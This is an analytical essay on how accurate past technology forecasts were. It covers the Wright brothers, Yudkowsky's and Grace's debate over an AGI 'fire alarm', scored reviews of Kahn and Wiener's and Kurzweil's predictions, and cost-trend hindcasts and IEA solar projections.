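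The forecasters could not have extended past growth in a straight line, because commercial service in the United States began only in 1983. By the industry association's counts, the country had 340,000 subscribers at the end of 1985 and 682,000 a year later, and it passed 900,000 in 1987. A straight line through the 1985 and 1986 counts gives 5.5 million for 2000, which is a twentieth of the actual number but six times the forecast. According to *The Economist*, McKinsey pointed to heavy handsets, weak batteries, patchy coverage and high prices. McKinsey seems to have estimated the market for the phones of 1980, which resembles the mistake Kurzweil complains about, that people forget how much their tools will improve.

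In a speech quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur gave the speech in Paris in November 1908, when he was famous, recalling the remark from memory seven years later as a joke against himself. In testimony for a later patent case, he remembered saying that people would not fly within the brothers' lifetime.

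Wilbur Wright was pessimistic about flight in 1901 because that summer's glider had produced only about a third of the lift calculated from the published tables, and he no longer trusted the tables. His pessimism had little to do with rates of progress. Over the following winter, he and his brother Orville built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements, which solved the problem.

Wilbur also said in the speech that he had avoided all predictions since 1901, but in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, dated 1 January 1908, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre near Paris. Wilbur had clearly misjudged how close his rivals were, though he could have replied that Farman's success wasn't independent, since French builders knew about the brothers'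 gliders.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses cases like Wright's to argue that no event before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives will make everyone agree that it is close. AGI is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, 10 percent did. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reacted. Yudkowsky thinks each person tries to look calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.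 In his view, people who want to postpone work on the dangers of AGI are waiting for an alarm of this kind.

Yudkowsky uses the historical cases to argue that no clear warning will come. He says that important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who are about to make them. Besides Wright, he cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and who produced one in 1942. The physicist Leo Szilard, the source of the story, recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten percent. Fermi's later success doesn't show that this estimate was wrong, and he took the possibility seriously enough to start measuring the neutrons himself within weeks.

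A commenter on the essay makes the same point with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty rolls, and should still expect to need twenty more just before the roll that succeeds. That last forecast is nineteen rolls too long, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

Wright's fifty years can be read this way. Suppose he meant an even chance of flight within fifty years and thought each year as likely as any other to bring the breakthrough. The chance of success within two years was then

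1 − 2^(−2/50) ≈ 2.7 percent

About three in a hundred sound forecasts of this kind would look as foolish as Wright's two years later. To show that inventors are biased, one would need to know how many said "fifty years" and then waited at least that long.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the inventors to have been biased, though. He claims only that a forecast of "fifty years" feels the same to the forecaster whether the real wait is fifty years or two, so it offers almost no reassurance. He adds that the date of an invention depends on the best knowledge anywhere, while most forecasters have only average knowledge and judge the difficulty of the remaining work by their current tools. At a conference, after several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. Only two answered, hesitantly.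 He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress.

Grace (2021), who founded AI Impacts, replies that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with a ringing alarm added, people surrounded by calm actors still stay in their seats. A 1979 fire in a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking sleepers, by giving people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, or because someone in authority has already decided that people must leave.

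More importantly, Grace says, people often come to worry about a danger without a single decisive event. A few scientists raised concerns about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), and others gradually followed. Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to worry. She thinks it delays the growth of concern, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it prevents that growth until it is too late.

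A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* finds little evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a risk, and lists Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters and global warming as failures. That objection weakens Grace's optimism more than her account of how concern spreads. On the narrower question of whether a milestone will bring general agreement that AGI is near, events have so far favoured Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near, and that AI reached each of them without bringing about that agreement.

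Yudkowsky attributes the slow reaction partly to forecasters not knowing how much work remains, and both writers say that people hide their worry from one another. Neither attributes it to linear thinking, and a group that understood compound growth perfectly could still have both problems.

### Forecasts that were far too early

Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to find. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Like Wright, Simon was working at the leading edge of his field, but he overestimated how quickly it would advance.

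In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over the United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies a power grid. Low funding explains part of the delay. In 1976, the US government's energy research agency projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, and no reactor at all under the lowest budget. Actual spending fell below the budgets that were projected to produce one. A forecast that depends on funding can be wrong even when the forecaster is right about the technology.

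Henry Adams predicted that the line of progress would become vertical by 2025. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended the law behind this forecast from coal to human thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion.

Pessimistic forecasts that proved wrong probably circulate more widely than optimistic ones because they make better stories. When an aeroplane flies or a phone sells by the hundred million, journalists look up the people who doubted it. When a technology fails to arrive, there is usually no single event to prompt anyone to revisit the old forecast. Collections of failed predictions are therefore better evidence of which failures people enjoy retelling than of which are common.

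### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and founder of the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored the entire list, which avoids selecting only the forecasts that make good stories.

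Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the forecast had come true, with 1 reserved for a "truly remarkable" prediction. A 3 meant it had not happened yet, a 4 meant it was "just wrong", and a 5 meant the rater wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

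About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated were cheap worldwide communication, the general use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation for hours or months and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Kahn and Wiener had expected far better, writing that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have thought each of the main hundred was more than 83 percent likely. This counts against a milder reading that Muehlhauser (2016) considers in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, on which they thought each item merely had a good chance. By the 83 percent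 standard, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were. Some, such as new techniques for keeping fit, are so vague that the raters could not agree on them. Kahn and Wiener sometimes denied that they were predicting anything, and the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. That may be a good defence of Kahn and Wiener's book as a guide to planning, but to decide whether people underestimate progress, we need to know how accurate the forecasts were.

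The misses are all overestimates, because the list includes only things that Kahn and Wiener expected. A forecast could fail only if the technology came late or not at all, and technologies they never thought of don't count as misses. A list like this can't show whether people overlook more than they overrate, but it does show that two of the most influential futurists of the 1960s expected a great deal that didn't happen.

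Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields. Computers and communication was the exception, with about 80 percent of its forecasts correct. If the fields were of roughly equal size, the other eight averaged about 40 percent. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology and falling costs, which allowed more people to experiment and contribute. The forecasters did best in the field with the clearest exponential growth, where Kurzweil's theory would lead us to expect the largest errors, and they expected too much in fields such as transport and medicine.

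However, Albright's panel judged only whether predicted developments arrived, not how far they went, so a forecast that came true could still have been an underestimate. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have counted as correct whether the forecaster imagined a large machine in every head office or a computer in every employee's pocket.

### Errors in timing

An archive can show whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late only if it records both the predicted and actual dates of events. For *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues gathered forecasts from government documents and other publications, extracted a checkable event from each, and compared its expected date with the real one. The work grew out of a study for the US Defense Department. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, wrote the original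 report in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. If linear thinking were the main source of error, late dates should have been much more common. One weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out events that had still not happened. Where the forecast date for such an event has passed, the forecast was too early, so including these cases would shift the balance towards early dates.

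Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts made the most forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative methods were best for predicting when. This supports a modest version of Kurzweil's advice, that someone who wants a date should extend a trend instead of asking for an impression.

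As in Albright's study, forecasts about computing were more accurate than those in other fields, and here so were forecasts about robots and autonomous machines. Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data. They report which factors were associated with accuracy rather than an overall hit rate, which would mean little because it would depend on how bold the collected forecasts were. New Space Economy also relays the original study's warning against forecasts without dates, measurable quantities or testable events, because the scorer has to decide what the forecaster meant.

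### Generous and strict scorers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a post arguing that the track record of futurists "seems fine". He had commissioned a research firm, Arb, to collect and score the long-range predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fiction was famous, so their forecasting records did not influence the choice. By Arb's count, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's scorable predictions came true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. Karnofsky found Asimov's result impressive, given how hard the predictions were.

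The programmer and blogger Dan Luu disagreed later that year. He thought Arb had been too generous with Karnofsky's three writers, giving them credit for loose or easy predictions. He scored a group of well-known futurists for accuracy and gave Patrick Dixon 10 percent, Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions too vague to score. Luu also found that forecasters with poor records tended to assume that a current exponential trend would continue and to know each subject only superficially, while the better ones in his sample knew a narrower field in detail.

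Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a hit rate near one half on difficult questions shows that it isn't. Luu wanted to know whether anyone should trust these particular forecasters, and a record well above chance can still be too poor to justify that trust. They also scored different people by different rules, so neither's percentages can be used to correct the other's.

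Both reviews contain many forecasts that were too early, especially about space. Clarke's timetable from the early 1960s has people landing on other planets by 1980 and colonising them by 2000. His dates for information technology were much more accurate. He predicted personal radios by about 1990 and a global library by about 2005, which are fair descriptions of the mobile phone and the Web. Clarke was writing soon after the first human space flights, when rockets were improving about as fast as computers. He seems to have expected both to keep improving at that rate, but only computers did.

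### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil's record is the most relevant here because he forecasts by extending exponential trends. If linear thinking were the main cause of forecasting errors, his method should have avoided most of them.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. In 2010 he scored his 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 percent were entirely or essentially correct.

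Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had outsiders repeat the exercise. He divided the same chapter into 172 predictions, and nine volunteers made just over 500 judgements, rating predictions as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A little over 40 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, and slightly more were false or weakly false. Armstrong thought this was a respectable result for forecasts made ten years ahead, but also a reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions.

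Much of the gap between scores probably comes from predictions about what people would ordinarily do. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. Dictation software was on sale in 2009, and some people used it every day, so a scorer who checks whether the technology existed will rate the prediction higher than one who checks whether most text was dictated.

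Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with more volunteers and 105 predictions. Only about a quarter of the judgements were true or weakly true, and about half were plainly false. Doubling the forecast horizon roughly halved the success rate, which is consistent with what Fye and colleagues found about time horizons.

When Kurzweil was wrong, he had almost always expected a technology too early. He expected people in 2009 to wear a dozen computers and people in 2019 to spend much of their time in convincing virtual reality. Several predictions that failed for 2009 came true later, including usable translation by telephone. In the 2005 talk, he predicted that in 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and bodies, every linked device would also act as a server, and images would go straight onto the retina. None of this was normal in 2010. He also expected search engines to offer information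 before users asked for it, which phones began to do a couple of years later.

Kurzweil's talk also showed exponential growth in the clock speed of microprocessors, the number of steps a chip takes per second, but that trend did not last. The fastest desktop chips then ran at 3.8 billion steps a second. If their speed had doubled every three years, they would now run at nearly 500 billion, but they run at a little over 6 billion. Heat stopped the exponential growth at about the time of the talk. Kurzweil can fairly answer that computing as a whole kept improving because chip makers put more processors on each chip, and that his theory says progress continues in this way. But a linear forecast of clock speed would have been more accurate than an exponential one.

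Most of Kurzweil's failed forecasts went wrong in the step from computing power to products and habits, so his record doesn't show that exponential thinking is wrong about computing power. People have to want a device, engineers have to make it comfortable, and someone has to sell it at a profit. These steps don't automatically speed up when chips get faster.

### Predicted dates for AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 statements about AI, mostly made since 1950, and extracted a date for human-level AI from 95 of them. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and predictions that had already failed looked just like those whose dates were still to come.

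They also tested Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people predict great inventions will arrive just in time for them to live to see them, but the data did not support it. Forecasters of every age tended to predict a date about twenty years away, which is soon enough to interest people but too distant to be quickly refuted.

Armstrong and Sotala could not calculate an ordinary hit rate for forecasts of human-level AI, because in 2012 no machine had reached that level. For the same reason, the only errors they could observe were forecasts that had expected AI too early. A 1970 forecast of AI for 2100 might turn out to be much too late, but nobody could have scored it in 2012.

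The die offers a fairer test. A forecast of twenty years isn't refuted when it is repeated twenty years later, if each forecaster meant an even chance within twenty years at a steady yearly risk. But if that had been the right estimate throughout, the chance of seeing no human-level AI in the 62 years from 1950 to 2012 would have been

2^(−62/20) ≈ 12 percent

So the forecasters as a group were probably too optimistic, though they could have been unlucky. The collection may also overstate forecasters' optimism, because people who expect AI in two hundred years have less reason to publish a date.

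### Amara's law

The stories of pessimists and the records of optimists might both be true if people expect too much of a technology at first and too little later. Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future in California, is credited with saying that we tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965, that people tend to overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

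Amara's law is often cited together with Kurzweil's linear view, but they make different predictions. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every ten years. One forecaster extends it in a straight line at its initial pace of 0.069 a year. A more enthusiastic forecaster also draws a straight line, but at 0.15 a year.

| Year | Actual value | Line at today's pace | Enthusiast's line |
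|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 40 | 16 | 3.8 | 7 |

A straight-line forecast at today's pace is too low from the start. Only the enthusiast's forecasts fit Amara's law, because they are too high for the first twenty years and too low after that. The law therefore requires too much excitement about the present as well as linear thinking. During those twenty years, it would also be hard to tell the enthusiast from someone who is simply too optimistic.

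Testing the law properly would require forecasts by the same people, about the same measured quantity, for several dates near and far. None of the archives has this. Kurzweil's book comes closest, with forecasts on similar topics for ten and twenty years ahead, and its optimism got worse with distance instead of turning into pessimism. But he was deliberately correcting for the error that the law describes, so his forecasts are weak evidence about people in general. Albright's list has a single horizon of 33 years, which most people would call the long run, and outside computing the forecasters still expected too much. Fye and colleagues cover many horizons and could test the law by separating early errors from late ones at each distance, but they report the balance of the two only for all forecasts combined.

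The history of individual inventions gives some support to the short-run half of the law. *Successful technologies being envisioned*, a set of reading notes, quotes the historian Jonathan Coopersmith's 2015 book on the fax machine, which says that proponents saw uses for it "years or decades ahead of their successful realization". Alexander Bain patented a fax machine in 1843, but offices adopted the technology in large numbers only in the 1980s. The fax machine did eventually succeed, however. With a technology that never does, such as human hibernation, people expect too much early on and never turn out to have expected too little in the long run.

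## Forecasts of cost and deployment set against the outcome

Forecasts of price and production are easier to score than predictions that never named a quantity, and for some products companies and governments have recorded the actual figures for decades. Researchers use these records for hindcasts, in which they give a forecasting method only the data up to some past year and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Energy experts and official bodies have also published many dated forecasts, so we can compare their errors with those of a simple formula.

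### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore wrote about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage per year:

p = p₀ × e^(−mt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years and m is the rate of decline. Costs are per unit, such as a watt of solar capacity, and are adjusted for inflation.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that cost depends on experience instead:

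p = p₀ × x^(−w)

x is cumulative production, meaning everything manufacturers have ever made, as a multiple of the total at the start. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent.

Suppose a device with this w costs $100 and its cumulative production doubles every two years. After ten years, or five doublings, it costs 100 × 0.8⁵, or $33, and after twenty years $11. Moore's law with a fall of 10.6 percent a year gives the same figures. The two laws agree whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate g, then x is e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg.

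Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. If factories make the same number of devices every year from year 10 on, cumulative production takes another decade to quadruple. The device then costs $21 in year 20 under Wright's law, but still $11 under Moore's.

### Hindcasts on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals and beer. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data up to then and forecast the cost in all later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. A formula that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the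 researchers dropped it.

Wright's law won narrowly, but the hindcasts supplied it with production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The law needs these figures because it gives the cost at a stated level of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

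Errors grow with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from household solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (with a range of 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (with a range of 0.4 to 11). The expected error therefore rises from a factor of two to about five. These ranges show the typical error, so the real cost could easily fall outside them.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks never wear off. The forecaster averages the yearly change over the last m years and continues it from the latest value. After τ years, the expected squared error, measured in units of the yearly shocks' variance, is

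(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from new shocks that accumulate over time. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error to the forecast every year. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 after one year, 60 after ten and 200 after twenty. Taking square roots, the error is typically five times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast, and nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast.

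Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, the formula fitted well.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias in either direction. Further out, extending the exponential trends slightly overestimated how far costs would fall.

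The real tendency to overestimate is probably stronger. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs fell significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would qualify. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive again might drop out of the sample, along with the failed forecasts about it. People also keep better price records for products that succeed.

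### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios for each energy source. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar capacity that successive editions expected the world to add each year against the capacity actually added. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes his finding that every edition since 2002 had assumed solar "would hardly grow or even contract". According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the new data, then again projected nearly flat annual installations.

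The 2009 edition, for example, projected that total capacity would rise from 23 gigawatts (billion watts) to 244 by 2030, or about ten gigawatts a year. The world passed 244 in 2016. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the main scenario of the 2018 edition had annual additions, at the time about 100 gigawatts, declining steadily until 2035. Actual additions reached 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

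A forecast of level annual additions implies that total capacity will grow in a straight line. This is the linear expectation Kurzweil describes, and no other long series of official forecasts matches it as closely.

The agency's newest forecast again implies little growth in annual additions. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the agency expects 3,600 gigawatts of new solar from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 a year. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that annual additions grew by around 12 percent in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, the six years would bring about 5,500 gigawatts. Hannam (2026), in *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, presents a new book on the agency's consistent underestimates.

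The forecast of level installations may be right this time. China installed nearly 370 of the 605 gigawatts, and its developers had hurried to finish projects before auctions replaced fixed tariffs in mid-2025. Installations there slowed in the second half of the year. Repeated errors in one direction are a good reason to distrust the next forecast, but they don't help predict how Chinese developers will respond to auctions.

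### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

The agency's main scenario works out what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, so the agency tells its critics that the scenario isn't a forecast. Governments kept adding support for solar, so every edition's projection would have been too low even if the analysts had made no mistakes.

But the agency also publishes explicit forecasts, and these were too low as well. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* shows that the 2022 forecast for growth in renewable capacity was 28 percent above the 2021 forecast and 76 percent above the 2020 forecast. The agency credited the energy crisis and the new policies adopted in response. That is plausible for 2022, but Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* reports that the agency had already raised its wind and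 solar forecast by more than 25 percent in the spring of 2021, well before the crisis.

Commercial forecasters, who are free to guess at future policy, did no better. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 gigawatts of new solar in 2021. The world added about 175. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected annual additions to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but they reached about 540 that year.

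In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of the cost of installing solar from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy use and the climate. The average projected fall between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection was as high as 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, so solar became 80 percent cheaper over the decade instead of 23 percent. Way and colleagues also looked at past projections of the cost of solar electricity that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation, and these were still far too high.

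The agency's reply therefore explains some of the gap in its long-range scenarios, but probably not most of it. Forecasters who did not assume fixed policies erred in the same direction, as did modellers who assumed very ambitious ones.

Many modellers accounted for compound growth by including Wright's law in their models. In such a model, cheaper solar leads to more installations, which make solar cheaper still. Without limits, the model would project solar growing faster than people think possible. Modellers therefore capped the growth of installations and set floors on solar's cost. Actual prices have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and leave them out.

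Linear thinking can't explain the cost projections either, because a straight line would have overestimated the fall, as with Timmers and Wagenaar's falling series. Solar's cost had been dropping by about 10 percent a year, so a straight line would have put it at zero by 2020. If the cost had kept falling by 10 percent a year, solar would have been 65 percent cheaper by then. The models projected a fall of only 23 percent, so their builders expected the trend to weaken sharply.

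The agency is much better at forecasting quantities that change slowly. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a study of all the *Outlooks* from 1993 to 2022, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, according to pv magazine. This doesn't show that the analysts understand compound growth, because a straight-line forecast is also fairly close when growth is slow. At 2 percent a year, a quantity grows by 49 percent in twenty years, while a straight line gives 40 percent.

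Extrapolating solar's growth without a limit has also failed. Farmer and Lafond, in an aside on production, noted that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied a little over 8 percent of electricity, which is only one part of energy use. They contrasted the extrapolation with an IEA scenario, optimistic by the agency's standards, in which solar reached 16 percent of electricity in 2050. That is about double the 2025 share, and solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. The extrapolation will therefore be much too high, and the scenario is very likely too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does. Production is limited by how much people can use, so it follows an S-curve.

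### Experts and trend models

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to estimate a technology's future cost and the range it will probably fall within. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares the results of such surveys with forecasts from four models that use either Moore's or Wright's law. It checks both against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, at most ten years after the forecasts' starting dates.

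The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were usually too narrow. The models' middle forecasts were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts of both were above the real cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

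The models' failure is more instructive than the experts' because the models extended exponential trends and were still too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in those years and drove costs down faster than before. If so, the same changes affected all six technologies, and the forecasts for them amount to something closer to one test than to six. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

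Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels went wrong in the same way. It started from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and projected a fall of about 10 percent a year, to 27 cents in 2024. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt. That price was still within the forecast's 95 percent range, which extends by a factor of nearly five in each direction.

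Other surveys of experts show similar errors. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports a 2020 survey in which specialists expected much lower costs for 2050 than specialists had five years earlier, because costs had fallen faster than the earlier group had predicted. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour for electric truck batteries in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

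The same paper recommends Wright's law instead. It finds that battery costs fall by 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative production and that production has grown by 60 percent a year. Its forecast for 2050 is $27 per kilowatt-hour. Going from $100 to $27 requires four doublings, which would take six years at 60 percent growth. The forecast must therefore assume that growth slows sharply, and the date depends far more on that assumption than on the well-measured 28 percent.

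Ajay Gambhir, a climate policy researcher, offers a social explanation for the experts' caution. He says in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost over ten years, even though solar has already had one. This resembles the fear of embarrassment that Yudkowsky and Grace discuss. An expert who correctly extrapolates the exponential trend in private may still publish a forecast of a smaller fall.

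Experts may also know things that researchers seldom ask about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation must be adapted to its site. Researchers then look up how quickly technologies of that type have become cheaper. In tests on three technologies, including solar panels and onshore wind, the method's cost ranges overlapped with the real costs by 83 to 100 percent.

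### Nuclear power and other technologies that stayed expensive

Solar power is a favourite example partly because it succeeded. Commercial nuclear power began at about the same time, and its output grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar's has in recent decades. In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was about 350, so a warning against linear thinking would have made the agency's forecast worse.

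According to Farmer and Lafond, electricity from American reactors became two to three times as expensive, and for several decades official and industry forecasts of its cost were too low by roughly a factor of three. Energy experts have therefore been much too optimistic about nuclear power and much too pessimistic about solar. Nuclear costs had been rising and solar costs falling, and the experts expected both trends to weaken. A forecaster who simply continued each trend would have done better on both.

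Carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from exhaust gases for storage or use, has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, according to Way and colleagues. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Drilling and mining technology has improved enormously, but companies have needed the improvements just to reach deposits that are harder to exploit. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

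A disappointing trend can improve, as it did with rockets after progress in space fell behind Arthur C. Clarke's timetable. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law since the first satellites but began to fall faster with experience around 2010. A forecaster working in 2009 would have seen no sign of the change in the data. The paper's central forecast is that the cost of taking a kilogram into orbit will drop from about $3,800 now to $300 in 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010.

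### Each technology's own trend

The hindcasts support the advice to extend exponential trends, but only the trend measured for the technology being forecast. Farmer and Lafond's estimates show how much these trends differ between technologies.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard drives | 44% | 14 months |
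| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 12 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years |
| American milk | 2% | 35 years |

All seven costs fall exponentially, so knowing only that a cost falls exponentially is of almost no use to a forecaster. Over twenty years, a transistor becomes about 22,000 times cheaper, while a litre of milk becomes about a third cheaper, a decline that a straight line would approximate well enough.

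Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates as complaining that information technology has "spoiled and deeply confused" people, because exponential improvement is rare. They reply that other products also improve exponentially, only more slowly than computers. They are right about the products in their database. But Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies show no lasting fall in cost, so Gates's warning is good practical advice for anyone who knows nothing else about a new technology.

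A person who believes that progress in general is exponential might expect reactors or houses to improve as computer chips have. The trend method, using the same formula for each, would have predicted rising costs for American reactors, flat prices for coal and rapid improvement for chips. Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power use the method properly, but his claim about progress as a whole is not based on a measured trend.

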